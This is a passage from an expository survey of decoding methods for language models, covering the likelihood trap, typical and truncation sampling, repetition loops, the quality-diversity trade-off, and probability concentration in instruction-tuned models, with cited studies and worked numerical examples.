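The two reasonable responses have perplexities close to the 12.38 that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text. The turning point of −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, so the best-rated text may be somewhat more predictable than ordinary human writing.

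The value −58 is a rough estimate, since each point on the rating curve averages only five continuations. It applies only to texts of this length, because log probability falls with every token. It also depends on the prompt. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the samples that Zhang and colleagues drew from the model for one prompt had a log probability above −58, compared with nearly half for some others.

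Zhang and colleagues tried to use the turning point to build a better decoding method. The method discarded every sample with a log probability above −58 and favoured the more probable of the rest, but raters liked its output less than that of the other methods in the study. In a separate test of paired texts with equal log probabilities, raters preferred those sampled at temperature 0.7 to those from ancestral sampling. The total probability of a text therefore leaves out something that readers notice. One likely reason is that very predictable words can offset bizarre ones in the total, as in the earlier mixture of word salad and loop.

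### Explanations of the trap

The coin example shows why the most probable sequence is unusual, but not why readers dislike it. Holtzman and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people avoid stating the obvious when they talk. Text in which every word is predictable gives the reader almost no new information.

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a testable hypothesis. They proposed that text seems human when its total surprise is close to the model's entropy, which is the average surprise of text sampled from the model. Text with much less surprise is dull, and text with much more is hard to process.

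To test this, they generated stories with GPT-2 Medium using several decoding methods, and five people rated each story. For every prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 ancestral samples. The surprise of the human-written story and the three best-rated generated ones was within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than that of ancestral samples. The worst-rated stories tended to have far too little surprise.

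This supports the hypothesis, but the right amount of surprise is not enough to make a text good. Ancestral samples have the right amount on average by definition, and readers often rate them badly. Text that is typical for the model is also not quite typical of human writing. If GPT-2 Large matched the distribution of human text perfectly, its ancestral samples would have about the same perplexity as human text, but Holtzman and colleagues measured 22.73 for the samples and 12.38 for human text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of such samples to training, which penalises a model for giving good text a low probability but does much less to stop it from giving bad text a high one.

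Others blame the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that Ott and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in machine translation by training on a much smaller, carefully checked set of examples. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone could check the enormous datasets used to train large language models as carefully.

This doesn't fully explain loops, because each word depends on the words before it, unlike a coin flip. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. This was true of the vast majority of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even of phrases made of random words. A loop that starts by accident can therefore become the most probable continuation.

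Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that truncation can make a repetition loop impossible to leave. Suppose a model has repeated a ten-token sentence so often that each token of the next copy has a probability of 0.95. Ancestral sampling has a 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 chance of completing another copy and only an 8 per cent chance of completing five, so it will probably escape soon. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the repeated token, so it cannot escape while these probabilities stay at 0.9 or above. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before truncation lowers that threshold to about 0.82.

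Chen and Wang tested this on eleven open models by repeating a passage up to 200 times in the context and measuring the probabilities. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of the sampled passages were inescapable over the last ten repetitions, compared with none under ancestral sampling. These figures measure how hard a loop is to leave, not how often one starts. When the models wrote freely with common default settings, prose prompts led to loops in none of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 7 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's. The rates rose to 21 and 16 per cent for prompts that asked for structured output, where repeated formatting is normal.

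### Typical sampling and the coin

Meister and colleagues designed typical sampling to produce text as surprising as human writing. They apply this requirement to every token, so that very predictable words cannot offset bizarre ones. At each step, the method starts with the token whose surprise is closest to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. It then adds the next closest tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, τ, and samples from that set.

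Requiring every token to be typical can still produce an untypical sequence, as the coin shows. Heads has a surprise of 0.74 bits and tails 1.32, and the entropy is 0.97, so heads is closer. If τ is 0.6 or lower, typical sampling keeps only heads and writes 100 heads in a row, the same untypical sequence as greedy search. If τ is 0.95, it keeps both sides and becomes ancestral sampling. Typical sequences reach their average surprise by mixing slightly predictable and slightly surprising flips, and a strict rule for each flip removes that mixture.

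Real vocabularies are much larger, and in practice typical sampling did about as well as its competitors. On stories by GPT-2 Large, nine sampling configurations averaged between 4.09 and 4.15 out of 5 in ratings, with standard errors of 0.02, while human stories averaged 4.12. Typical sampling with τ = 0.2 had the highest rating but also the lowest MAUVE score, 0.78, compared with 0.96 for τ = 0.95. The clearest advantage of typical sampling was that repetition stayed near the human level for most values of τ, whereas many values of k and p produced repetitive stories.

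### Human words that truncation removes

Truncation keeps out nonsense, but it also removes words that a person would have chosen. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often this happens. They took a human text and gave a model everything before a certain token. They then applied a truncation rule and checked whether the token that the writer actually used was still available. After repeating this for every token, they calculated

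exclusion rate = human tokens outside the kept set / all human tokens.

They applied the measure to 5,261 English texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports) with five open models. Top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded about 18 per cent of the human tokens, while top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9 each excluded about 8 per cent. The writer's token was usually the model's most or second most probable token (median rank 1 to 2), but some tokens ranked so low that the mean rank was between 50 and 155. If exclusions were independent, a method that excluded 8 per cent of tokens could generate only about one in 4,000 human passages of 100 tokens. Exclusions may cluster, so this is only a rough estimate.

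The excluded words tend to be the informative ones. In a separate test with three sizes of GPT-2, top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 42.4 per cent of tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12.0 per cent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

Some rules exclude fewer human-written tokens because they set a minimum probability. Epsilon sampling removes every token below a fixed minimum, such as 0.0003. Eta sampling does the same but lowers the minimum when the model is very uncertain. The table comes from a second analysis of the same five models, which gives slightly different figures for some rules.

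| Rule | Probability removed | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, floor 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% | 91 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% | 211 |
| Eta, setting 0.0009 | 5% | 5.3% | 89 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% | 50 |
| Typical, τ = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% | 91 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% | 10 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 54% | 54.9% | 8 |

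The first two columns of figures nearly match, so any rule that removes 8 per cent of the probability removes about 8 per cent of the human tokens. The advantage of a floor is that no other rule can keep more probability with the same average number of tokens. Suppose the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.92 and 0.05. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the first, but where the probabilities are spread thinly, it keeps hundreds of tokens with almost no probability each. A floor keeps the 0.05 token and drops the very improbable ones.

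Typical sampling with τ = 0.2 does worst, excluding more than half of the words that people used, but Meister and colleagues' raters gave its stories the highest average score.

A method that can reach the tokens a person chose may still produce bad text. Ancestral sampling excludes no tokens, yet it produced the story about "Bolivian Cavalleros". The exclusion rate shows whether a method could have produced the human text, but not what it will produce instead. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not have people rate the text that floors produce, and they found almost no relation between how easily a classifier identifies machine text and how people rate it.

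### Remedies

Adding randomness can break loops, but it can also bring back nonsense. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made ten open models write 16,000 tokens each and had another language model score the text in sections. At temperature 1, scores for all the truncation rules started at about 5 out of 10 and fell to about 2.5. The models could not end their texts, which may account for some of the decline. At temperature 2, top-p sampling kept about 90,000 tokens at a typical step, up from two, and the text was incoherent from the first paragraph.

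Another approach is to lower the logits of tokens that would continue a repetition. A popular penalty called DRY grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, it stops counting at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so a loop of short lines receives only a small penalty. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already appeared. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, this reduced the number of loops from 167 to 34. However, DRY's original penalty lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, probably because calculations have to repeat numbers and symbols.

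Truncation and penalties both leave a further problem, which is that models put too much probability on the same few common words. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, found that human writers choose tokens ranked third to twelfth much more often than standard decoding methods do. Removing the least probable tokens cannot correct this. Their method, Variance-Calibrated Modulation, instead changes the logits before truncation:

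new logit = logit + α × [(logit − prior logit) − count × σ].

The prior logit is the logit the model gives a token without context, so subtracting it favours words that the context has made more likely over words that are common everywhere. The count is the number of times the token has appeared in the last 128 tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that step. Scaling the penalty by σ makes it stronger when the logits are widely spread, as they tend to be in a loop. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the whole change.

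For example, suppose "forest" has a logit of 6, a prior logit of 3 and one recent appearance, while "cliff" has a logit of 5, a prior logit of 1 and no recent appearance. With σ = 2 and α = 0.5, the new logits are 6 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 6.5 for "forest" and 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 for "cliff". "Forest" was 2.7 times as probable as "cliff", but now "cliff" is 1.6 times as probable as "forest", a reversal that truncation alone could not produce.

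Ding and colleagues added the method to nine sampling methods and had Qwen3-8B continue 1,314 Wikipedia passages. The average MAUVE score rose from 2.21 to 14.04 out of 100, and two language models acting as judges preferred the new text in every case. However, the original text was extremely repetitive, and the new text was still poor. With top-p sampling, the share of repeated two-token sequences fell from 81 to 59 per cent. LLaMA-3-8B wrote much better text without the method and gained less from it. Its MAUVE score rose from 84.07 to 86.62 with top-p sampling and from 73.40 to 87.47 with min-p. The best value of α depends on the task, and Ding and colleagues say that more extensive human evaluation is still needed.

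Changing the model itself can also change how it ranks tokens. Carlsson and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a small set of texts until it has almost memorised them makes greedy search less repetitive, an effect they call hyperfitting. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, reproduced it by training the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 2,000 samples. The share of distinct words in its greedy output rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and the share of repeated two-word sequences fell from 0.59 to 0.14.

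To test whether the training had only made the model more confident, Li and colleagues lowered the original model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the retrained one. The output remained as repetitive as before, which was almost certain to happen because temperature does not change which token is most probable. A more informative finding is that the two models disagreed about the most probable token in 43 per cent of cases. In a separate sample, about 13 per cent of the tokens that the retrained model chose had ranked below tenth in the original. The retrained model's output was more varied, but the model was much worse at predicting new human text, which is what ordinary training is meant to improve.

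## Does more diversity always cost quality?

When a model already writes readable text, settings that make its output more varied usually lower readers' ratings. But if the model is stuck repeating itself, a little more randomness makes its text both more varied and better. Studies disagree about the trade-off partly because some evaluate text with far more repetition than others.

### Putting a price on diversity

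Zhang and colleagues wrote the aim of open-ended generation as a single formula:

G = Q + λH.

Q is the average rating that people give to a configuration's texts, and H is the entropy of its distribution over whole texts for a given prompt. The earlier examples used the entropy of a single token choice. With natural logarithms, an entropy of H corresponds to about e^H equally likely texts. The weight λ is the value of diversity in a given task, which is high for chat or storytelling and near zero for translation. Greedy and beam search always return the same text for a prompt, so their H is zero and their G equals Q.

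Suppose method A has Q = 3.0 and H = 2, and method B has Q = 2.6 and H = 3. B offers the equivalent of about 2.7 times as many equally likely texts, but its rating is 0.4 points lower. The totals, Q + λH, are 3.0 + 2λ for A and 2.6 + 3λ for B, so which method is better depends on λ. A scores higher when λ is below 0.4, and B does when it is above.

Some methods never have the highest G, whatever the weight. Method C, with Q = 2.5 and H = 2, is worse than both A and B. Method D, with Q = 2.7 and H = 2.5, never has the highest G either, although neither A nor B dominates it. This ranking is right, because tossing a coin before each text to choose between A and B would give an average rating of 2.8 and an entropy of at least 2.5, which beats D.

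The formula has two weaknesses. First, entropy grows with the length of the text, so a λ that suits 30-token replies is far too large for 300-token stories. Second, entropy also rises with useless variety. Thirty tokens drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 have an entropy of 325, while thirty tokens produced by ancestral sampling from GPT-2 Large have about 94, based on the perplexity of 22.73 given earlier. If readers rated the random tokens 1 and the GPT-2 Large samples 3, the random tokens would have the higher G at any λ above 0.009.

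### Comparing whole curves

Most sampling methods have a setting that trades quality for diversity, so comparing one configuration per method may only show which method was run at a more cautious setting. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to write text that a second network cannot tell apart from human text. Several research groups had reported that GANs wrote better text than ordinary language models.

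One popular test used artificial data from a small network with known probabilities, so researchers could calculate exactly how probable each generated sample was under that network. Lower scores mean more probable samples.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
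| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Caccia and colleagues found that lowering the temperature was enough to beat every GAN on a test that ignores diversity. A model that repeats a single sequence gets the best possible score on this test. They also saw the entropy of their own GAN drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so part of the progress reported for GANs may have been an accidental reduction in temperature.

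In a temperature sweep, a researcher generates text from each model at many temperatures, measures quality and diversity at each one, and plots a curve for each model. If the curves cross, one model is better when diversity matters more and the other when quality matters more. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model is better no matter how much weight diversity gets.

On news text, quality was measured by BLEU against human sentences and diversity by self-BLEU, both with sequences of up to five words. Lower self-BLEU means more varied text. LeakGAN scored 0.27 for BLEU and 0.51 for self-BLEU, and an ordinary model at temperature 0.8 did better on both, with 0.32 and 0.41. SeqGAN, with 0.09 and 0.27, produced worse but more varied text than the ordinary model did at that temperature. When the temperature was changed to match SeqGAN's diversity, the ordinary model still had the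 better BLEU score.

However, a curve is reliable only if its quality score is reliable. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the model's BLEU score matched that of real news, the samples made little sense. To get consistently good samples, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU was twice as high as for real text.

In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019) used a recurrent network trained on film subtitles to write ten replies to each of 100 lines of film dialogue. Three people judged whether each reply was fluent, adequate and interesting, and the table gives the average of these yes-or-no judgments. The last column is the share of two-word sequences across the ten replies that are distinct.

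| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 0.950 | 0.621 | 0.336 | 0.45 |
| Beam search, width 100, clustered | 0.944 | 0.599 | 0.346 | 0.70 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.758 | 0.399 | 0.388 | 0.80 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.745 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.80 |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.550 | 0.303 | 0.386 | 0.87 |
| Human reply | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.636 | – |

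Fluency and adequacy fall as diversity rises. For the prompt "Look, nobody knows we did it", beam search produced replies such as "I don't know what's going on", while ancestral sampling produced "Same time you pick us up at six and get we." Interestingness hardly changes, and no method comes near the human replies. Ippolito and colleagues had expected more diverse replies to be more interesting, and concluded that the usual diversity statistics don't capture what people mean by diversity.

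Clustered beam search is an exception to the trade-off. It generates 100 candidates, groups them by meaning and keeps the most probable ones from the larger groups. Diversity rises from 0.45 to 0.70, while fluency and adequacy fall by 0.006 and 0.022. The drawback is mainly the extra computing time. Ippolito and colleagues found that increasing diversity by changing a setting such as temperature lowers quality, but generating many texts and choosing among them can avoid much of that loss.

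The overall winner for dialogue came from ranking the methods on each measure and giving diversity half the total weight. Choosing that weight amounts to choosing λ, and a different weight could have produced a different winner.

### Methods at equal diversity

Zhang and colleagues ran the first large comparison of decoding methods across the whole range between quality and diversity, using human ratings. They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of 48 web texts and had it generate exactly 30 more tokens. They tested temperature, top-k, top-p and selective sampling, which they designed to avoid the likelihood trap. They ran each method at five settings and generated ten texts per prompt with each of the 20 configurations.

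Crowdworkers graded five continuations of the same prompt at a time. Because people agreed more on which of two texts was better than on absolute grades, Zhang and colleagues converted the grades into comparisons, giving +1 to the better text, −1 to the worse, and 0 to both in a tie. There were 1,930 sets of five, and each set yields ten pairs, each counted from both sides. The study's 38,000 ratings therefore come from 9,650 grades and are not independent. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.196 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but when two separate groups rated the same texts, their ratings put the methods in the same order.

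Ratings fell as entropy rose, and ancestral sampling had both the highest entropy and the lowest rating. Temperature, top-k and top-p sampling were about equally good at equal entropy, except at low entropy, where top-p was best, followed by top-k and then temperature.

The three methods give similar results at high diversity partly because they become the same method there. Top-k with k equal to the whole vocabulary, top-p with p = 1 and temperature 1 are all ancestral sampling. Similarly, k = 1, p near 0 and temperature near 0 are all greedy search. The three curves therefore share both endpoints and can differ only in between. Comparing top-k at k = 5 with top-p at p = 0.95, for example, would mostly compare two points on nearly the same curve.

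Two decoding methods can be about equally diverse and still give the same tokens different probabilities, as the earlier five-token example shows. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 has an entropy of 1.38 bits, and a temperature of 0.6 has 1.40. But temperature raises the probability of "forest" to 0.69 and leaves "moon" at 0.015, while top-p gives "forest" only 0.59 and removes "moon". If every step of a 30-token text had these probabilities, temperature sampling would pick "moon" at least once 36 per cent of the time. This may be why top-p beat temperature when both were used at cautious settings.

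Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, found that top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling received similar quality ratings when their settings gave equal diversity, such as k = 30, p = 0.80 and temperature 0.85. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on news, had it write continuations of 40 to 50 tokens, and collected 25 ratings for each of 200 texts per configuration. Raters judged how likely each sentence was to appear in a news article, with "Very Expected" as the top grade. That wording rewards predictability, so it may favour low diversity more than a question about enjoyment would.

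Nadeem and colleagues then asked why the methods perform alike. All three lower the entropy of the next-token distribution and keep the tokens in the same order. They also preserve the relative gaps between the log probabilities of the tokens that remain. Nadeem and colleagues built new methods that broke one of these rules at a time:

- One method adjusted the temperature at every step to reach a fixed entropy, which sometimes meant raising it. Quality fell drastically, and a sentence about Steven Spielberg's film studio ended in a string of invented names.
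- Another mixed a little random noise into the top-k probabilities, which disturbed the gaps. Quality fell further as the noise increased.
- A third removed tokens at random but never the most probable one. It did as well as the standard methods, although it broke the rule about order.

The contrast suggests that how far diversity lowers quality depends on where a method adds it. Extra randomness does a lot of harm at steps where the model is nearly certain of the next token, and the fixed-entropy method adds it at those steps. A version that lowered the entropy at uncertain steps but never raised it performed as well as top-k and top-p.

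### Temperature for tokens and for texts

Temperature could also apply to whole texts instead of single tokens. Suppose a story continues with "forest" or "town", each with probability 0.5. After "forest" comes "path" (0.8) or "fire" (0.2), and after "town" comes "hall" or "square" (0.5 each). The four texts have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 for whole texts squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the share of texts with "forest" from 0.50 to 0.17 / 0.295 = 0.58. Applied token by token, any temperature leaves "forest" at 0.50, because "forest" and "town" are equally probable.

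Zhang and colleagues proved that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the one that applies temperature to the probabilities of whole texts has the highest average log probability. If log probability were the same as quality, this distribution would give the best possible trade-off between quality and diversity. Selective sampling approximates it while leaving out the texts in the likelihood trap, but raters liked selective sampling least.

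Caccia and colleagues had tried two related methods, one that discards improbable sentences after generating them and a randomised beam search. On their automatic scores, both gave a slightly better trade-off between quality and diversity than adjusting the temperature. But their quality score was the probability of the generated text under another language model, so it favoured the kind of high-probability text that these methods select. Human readers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not show the same preference, although the models and texts were different.

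### The same methods on five tasks

Wiher and colleagues compared decoding methods on translation, summarisation, dialogue, story generation and unprompted generation to test whether the trade-off holds across different kinds of text. In translation and summarisation, more diverse output was worse. In story generation and unprompted generation, quality and diversity rose almost together.

This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found a clear trade-off between diversity and quality in open-ended text. Repetition loops may explain the difference. The table shows the results for stories generated by the medium-sized GPT-2.

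| Method | Stories ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 98.5% | 1.09 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 90.7% | 1.11 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 88.0% | 1.11 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 5.7% | 6.33 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.5% | 7.38 |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.1% | 32.98 |
| Human stories | 0% | 19.28 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of outputs outside story generation ended in a loop, so greedy and beam search produced normal summaries but broken stories.

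A loop lowers the rating of a story, and in this study it also lowers the diversity score. Wiher and colleagues measured diversity across samples by joining all the outputs for a prompt into one long text and counting distinct n-grams. If one output is "the cat sat" four times and another is "a dog ran" four times, the joined text has 23 two-word sequences, of which 7 are distinct, a share of 0.30. Two identical copies of "The cat sat by the window and watched the rain until dark" have 12 distinct sequences out of 23, or 0.52, so they score as more diverse than the two unrelated loops. The score combines repetition within each text with differences between texts, so loops reduce it even when every loop is different.

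The choice of settings also makes quality appear to rise with diversity. Wiher and colleagues ran one or two settings of each method and took p = 0.85 from earlier work that had found the best values for stories. Their comparison therefore had methods that produce repetitive loops at the low-diversity end and a well-chosen p near the middle, which would suggest a rising line even if quality fell again at higher diversity.

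### Do loops explain the difference?

In the earlier study, *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020), DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues trained the medium-sized GPT-2 on stories from an online forum. The model then responded to 100 prompts at each of seven settings of p, from greedy search to ancestral sampling. Five people rated each of the 700 stories for interest, coherence, fluency and relevance. If loops are responsible, quality should rise with p until the loops disappear, then fall as p increases further.

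In DeLucia and colleagues' study, stories were degenerate at p = 0.3 and below. Ratings for coherence, fluency and relevance were highest at p = 0.7, ratings for interest were highest at p = 0.9, and all four fell beyond 0.9. The share of distinct n-grams rose throughout as p increased. They concluded that the trade-off is weaker in stories than in other tasks, and suggested that stories gain from variety because they need not be realistic. Interest peaking at a higher p fits this idea, but the differences in interest from p = 0.7 upwards were not statistically significant. Agreement between raters was also even lower than in Zhang and colleagues' study (kappa between 0.10 and 0.13).

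The length of the texts points the same way.

| Study | Text | Length in tokens | Ratings as diversity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Web articles | 30 | Fall |
| Nadeem and colleagues | News | 40–50 | Fall |
| DeLucia and colleagues | Stories | Up to about 256 | Rise, then fall |
| Wiher and colleagues | Stories | 248–922 on average, by method | Rise |

A 30-token continuation can copy the prompt once but is too short for a long loop. In Wiher and colleagues' test, greedy search produced stories averaging 922 tokens, and nearly all of them ended by repeating a phrase. The studies also differ in model, prompts and questions to raters, so the table is suggestive at best. None of the four studies varied the length while keeping everything else fixed, which would be a cleaner test.

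The main difficulty for this explanation is dialogue, where Wiher and colleagues also found that quality and diversity rose together, although loops were rare. Yet their average ratings for each method show the usual trade-off. Diverse beam search, a variant that penalises similarity between the texts it keeps, averaged 4.69 out of 8, top-k 4.23, top-p 3.91 and ancestral sampling, the most diverse method, 3.33. The positive relation therefore probably comes from differences between prompts or individual replies. Some prompts may allow replies that are both varied and good, and a relation that arises this way would not show the effect of changing the decoding method.

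Whether diversity costs quality also depends on how diversity is measured. DeLucia and colleagues also compared whole stories by the distance between their sentence embeddings, which measures difference in meaning. As p rose from 0.7 to 0.95, the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.125 to 0.227, but the distance between stories fell from 0.741 to 0.677. They explain that stories at low p went wrong in different ways, which made them look unlike one another. So as a model stops repeating itself and quality improves, diversity rises by the n-gram measure but falls by the embedding measure.

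In another experiment in the same study, DeLucia and colleagues kept p at 0.7 and raised diversity with a different method, which they applied only to the first 20 tokens. Like Variance-Calibrated Modulation, it penalises phrases that are common everywhere. It does this by subtracting a fraction of a text's log probability without the prompt from its log probability with the prompt. With a fraction of 0.1, all four ratings improved and the text became more varied. At 0.2, interest and relevance improved further but fluency and coherence began to fall, and larger fractions tended to lower all four ratings. The moderate increase in diversity did not lower quality, because the method removed generic phrases instead of letting in improbable ones.

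### Moving the curve

Among the settings in these experiments, ancestral sampling gives the most diverse text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* shows that human writing is more diverse still. It compared model continuations with the real ones using a diversity score based on similarity between texts instead of shared n-grams. With 20,000 samples from OLMo, the score fell short of the training text by 119.70 for greedy search, 51.27 for top-p and 41.27 for ancestral sampling. The gap remained even where the n-gram shares came close to those of real text. Human text is both more varied and better than a model's samples, so the trade-off must come at least partly from the model.

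Recent research tries to reach combinations of quality and diversity that older decoding settings cannot. Several papers use diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) plots the perplexity of 256 samples under GPT-2 Large against their entropy, for between 32 and 1,024 steps. At equal entropy, its model had lower perplexity with 64 steps than a standard masked diffusion model had with 1,024. Repetitive text has low entropy as well as low perplexity, so comparing models at equal entropy gives it no advantage over varied text.

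*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports more diverse stories without a loss in quality. Its method generated 16 stories for each of 250 prompts. These stories were the most diverse in both wording and meaning, and they scored as high as or slightly higher than those from the other methods on creativity, coherence, writing quality and relevance. GPT-4o did the scoring, so human readers might notice a loss in quality that it missed.

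Raising diversity can still reduce quality. On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, *G2* (2025) found that one competing approach lowered the quality score by 3.47 points. The paper's own method had the highest diversity score with Llama 3 8B Instruct while keeping quality high. The quality scores came from a separate language model trained to predict human preferences.

The largest gains come from newer models' ability to follow instructions, which GPT-2 lacked. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses this ability, instead of the randomness of individual tokens, to vary responses. With 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8 in open-ended chat, its responses were 7.1 times as diverse as those from direct sampling, on a measure that controls for quality. It needed only about 23 responses to cover as many distinct kinds of answer as the next best method, asking the model to answer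 as different personas, covered with 256.

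## How much can decoding still change in models tuned to follow instructions?

Most of the comparisons so far used base models, which only continue text. Chat assistants are base models that have been tuned. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example responses to instructions. In preference tuning, they train it to favour the kind of response that raters preferred. A tuned model often gives most of its probability to a single token, so temperature and truncation have much less effect.

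### Fewer choices at each step

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this effect in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens available at each step. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, using top-p sampling with p = 0.9. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Tuning generally had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

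Small reductions in the branching factor compound over a text. For one public series of models writing stories, the branching factor was 4.05 before tuning, 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.17 after preference tuning. If these values stayed constant over a 20-token opening sentence, the base model would have the equivalent of 4.05²⁰, or about 1.4 trillion, equally likely sentences, and the preference-tuned model would have about 5 million. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the reduction in this series, but preference tuning caused more of it than supervised fine-tuning did in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

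Suppose tuning raises the probability of "forest" in the earlier five-token example from 0.50 to 0.95 and shrinks the other four probabilities in proportion. The table gives the probability of "forest" under several decoding settings.

| Setting | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.999 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Top-p = 0.8 | 0.59 | 1 |
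| Min-p = 0.15 | 0.53 | 1 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 halves the probability of "forest" in the base model but lowers it by less than a fifth in the tuned one. In the tuned model, both truncation rules leave only the most likely token, so they give the same result as greedy search.

Yang and colleagues tested this sensitivity on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, comparing cautious settings (temperature 0.6, p = 0.9) with ancestral sampling. Switching to ancestral sampling lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent in the base version and from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent in the tuned one. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, accuracy fell from 54.0 to 37.0 per cent in the base version and from 63.0 to 50.5 per cent in the tuned one, so the small tuned model still lost about a fifth of its accuracy. These questions have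 one right answer, so the results show how much decoding affects correctness but are weak evidence about variety in stories.

The result agrees with earlier work by Shi and colleagues. They found in 2024 that the performance of decoding methods depends strongly on the task and the model's size, tuning and numerical precision, as Kong and Lin (2026) report in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*.

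Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning leaves the base model's variety in place but steers the model away from it. In their view, tuned models learn stock openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write. To test this, they had a base model write and a small tuned model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor also tends to fall as the text gets longer, so random sampling has the widest choice of plausible words at the start of a response.

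### Similar answers from one model and from many

A model with few choices at each step tends to give similar answers when asked the same question again. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures this by sampling ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models at temperature 1. It counts two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, as judged by a classifier that agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of the test pairs.

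On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct responses out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Small models gave more. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. However, some of the distinct responses were poor answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had the highest count, 6.74, but scored below GPT-4o on a measure that also included quality (2.81 against 3.27 out of 10).

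For comparison, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves. They named eight different cars when asked for the best car of 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published answers. The human group was small and came from one institution, so Zhang, Diddee and colleagues treat its diversity as a lower bound on human diversity.

Different models also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between responses to the same prompt, on a scale where 1 means identical. At temperature 1 and p = 0.9, the average similarity among one model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 reduced the most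 extreme repetition, but 61.2 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

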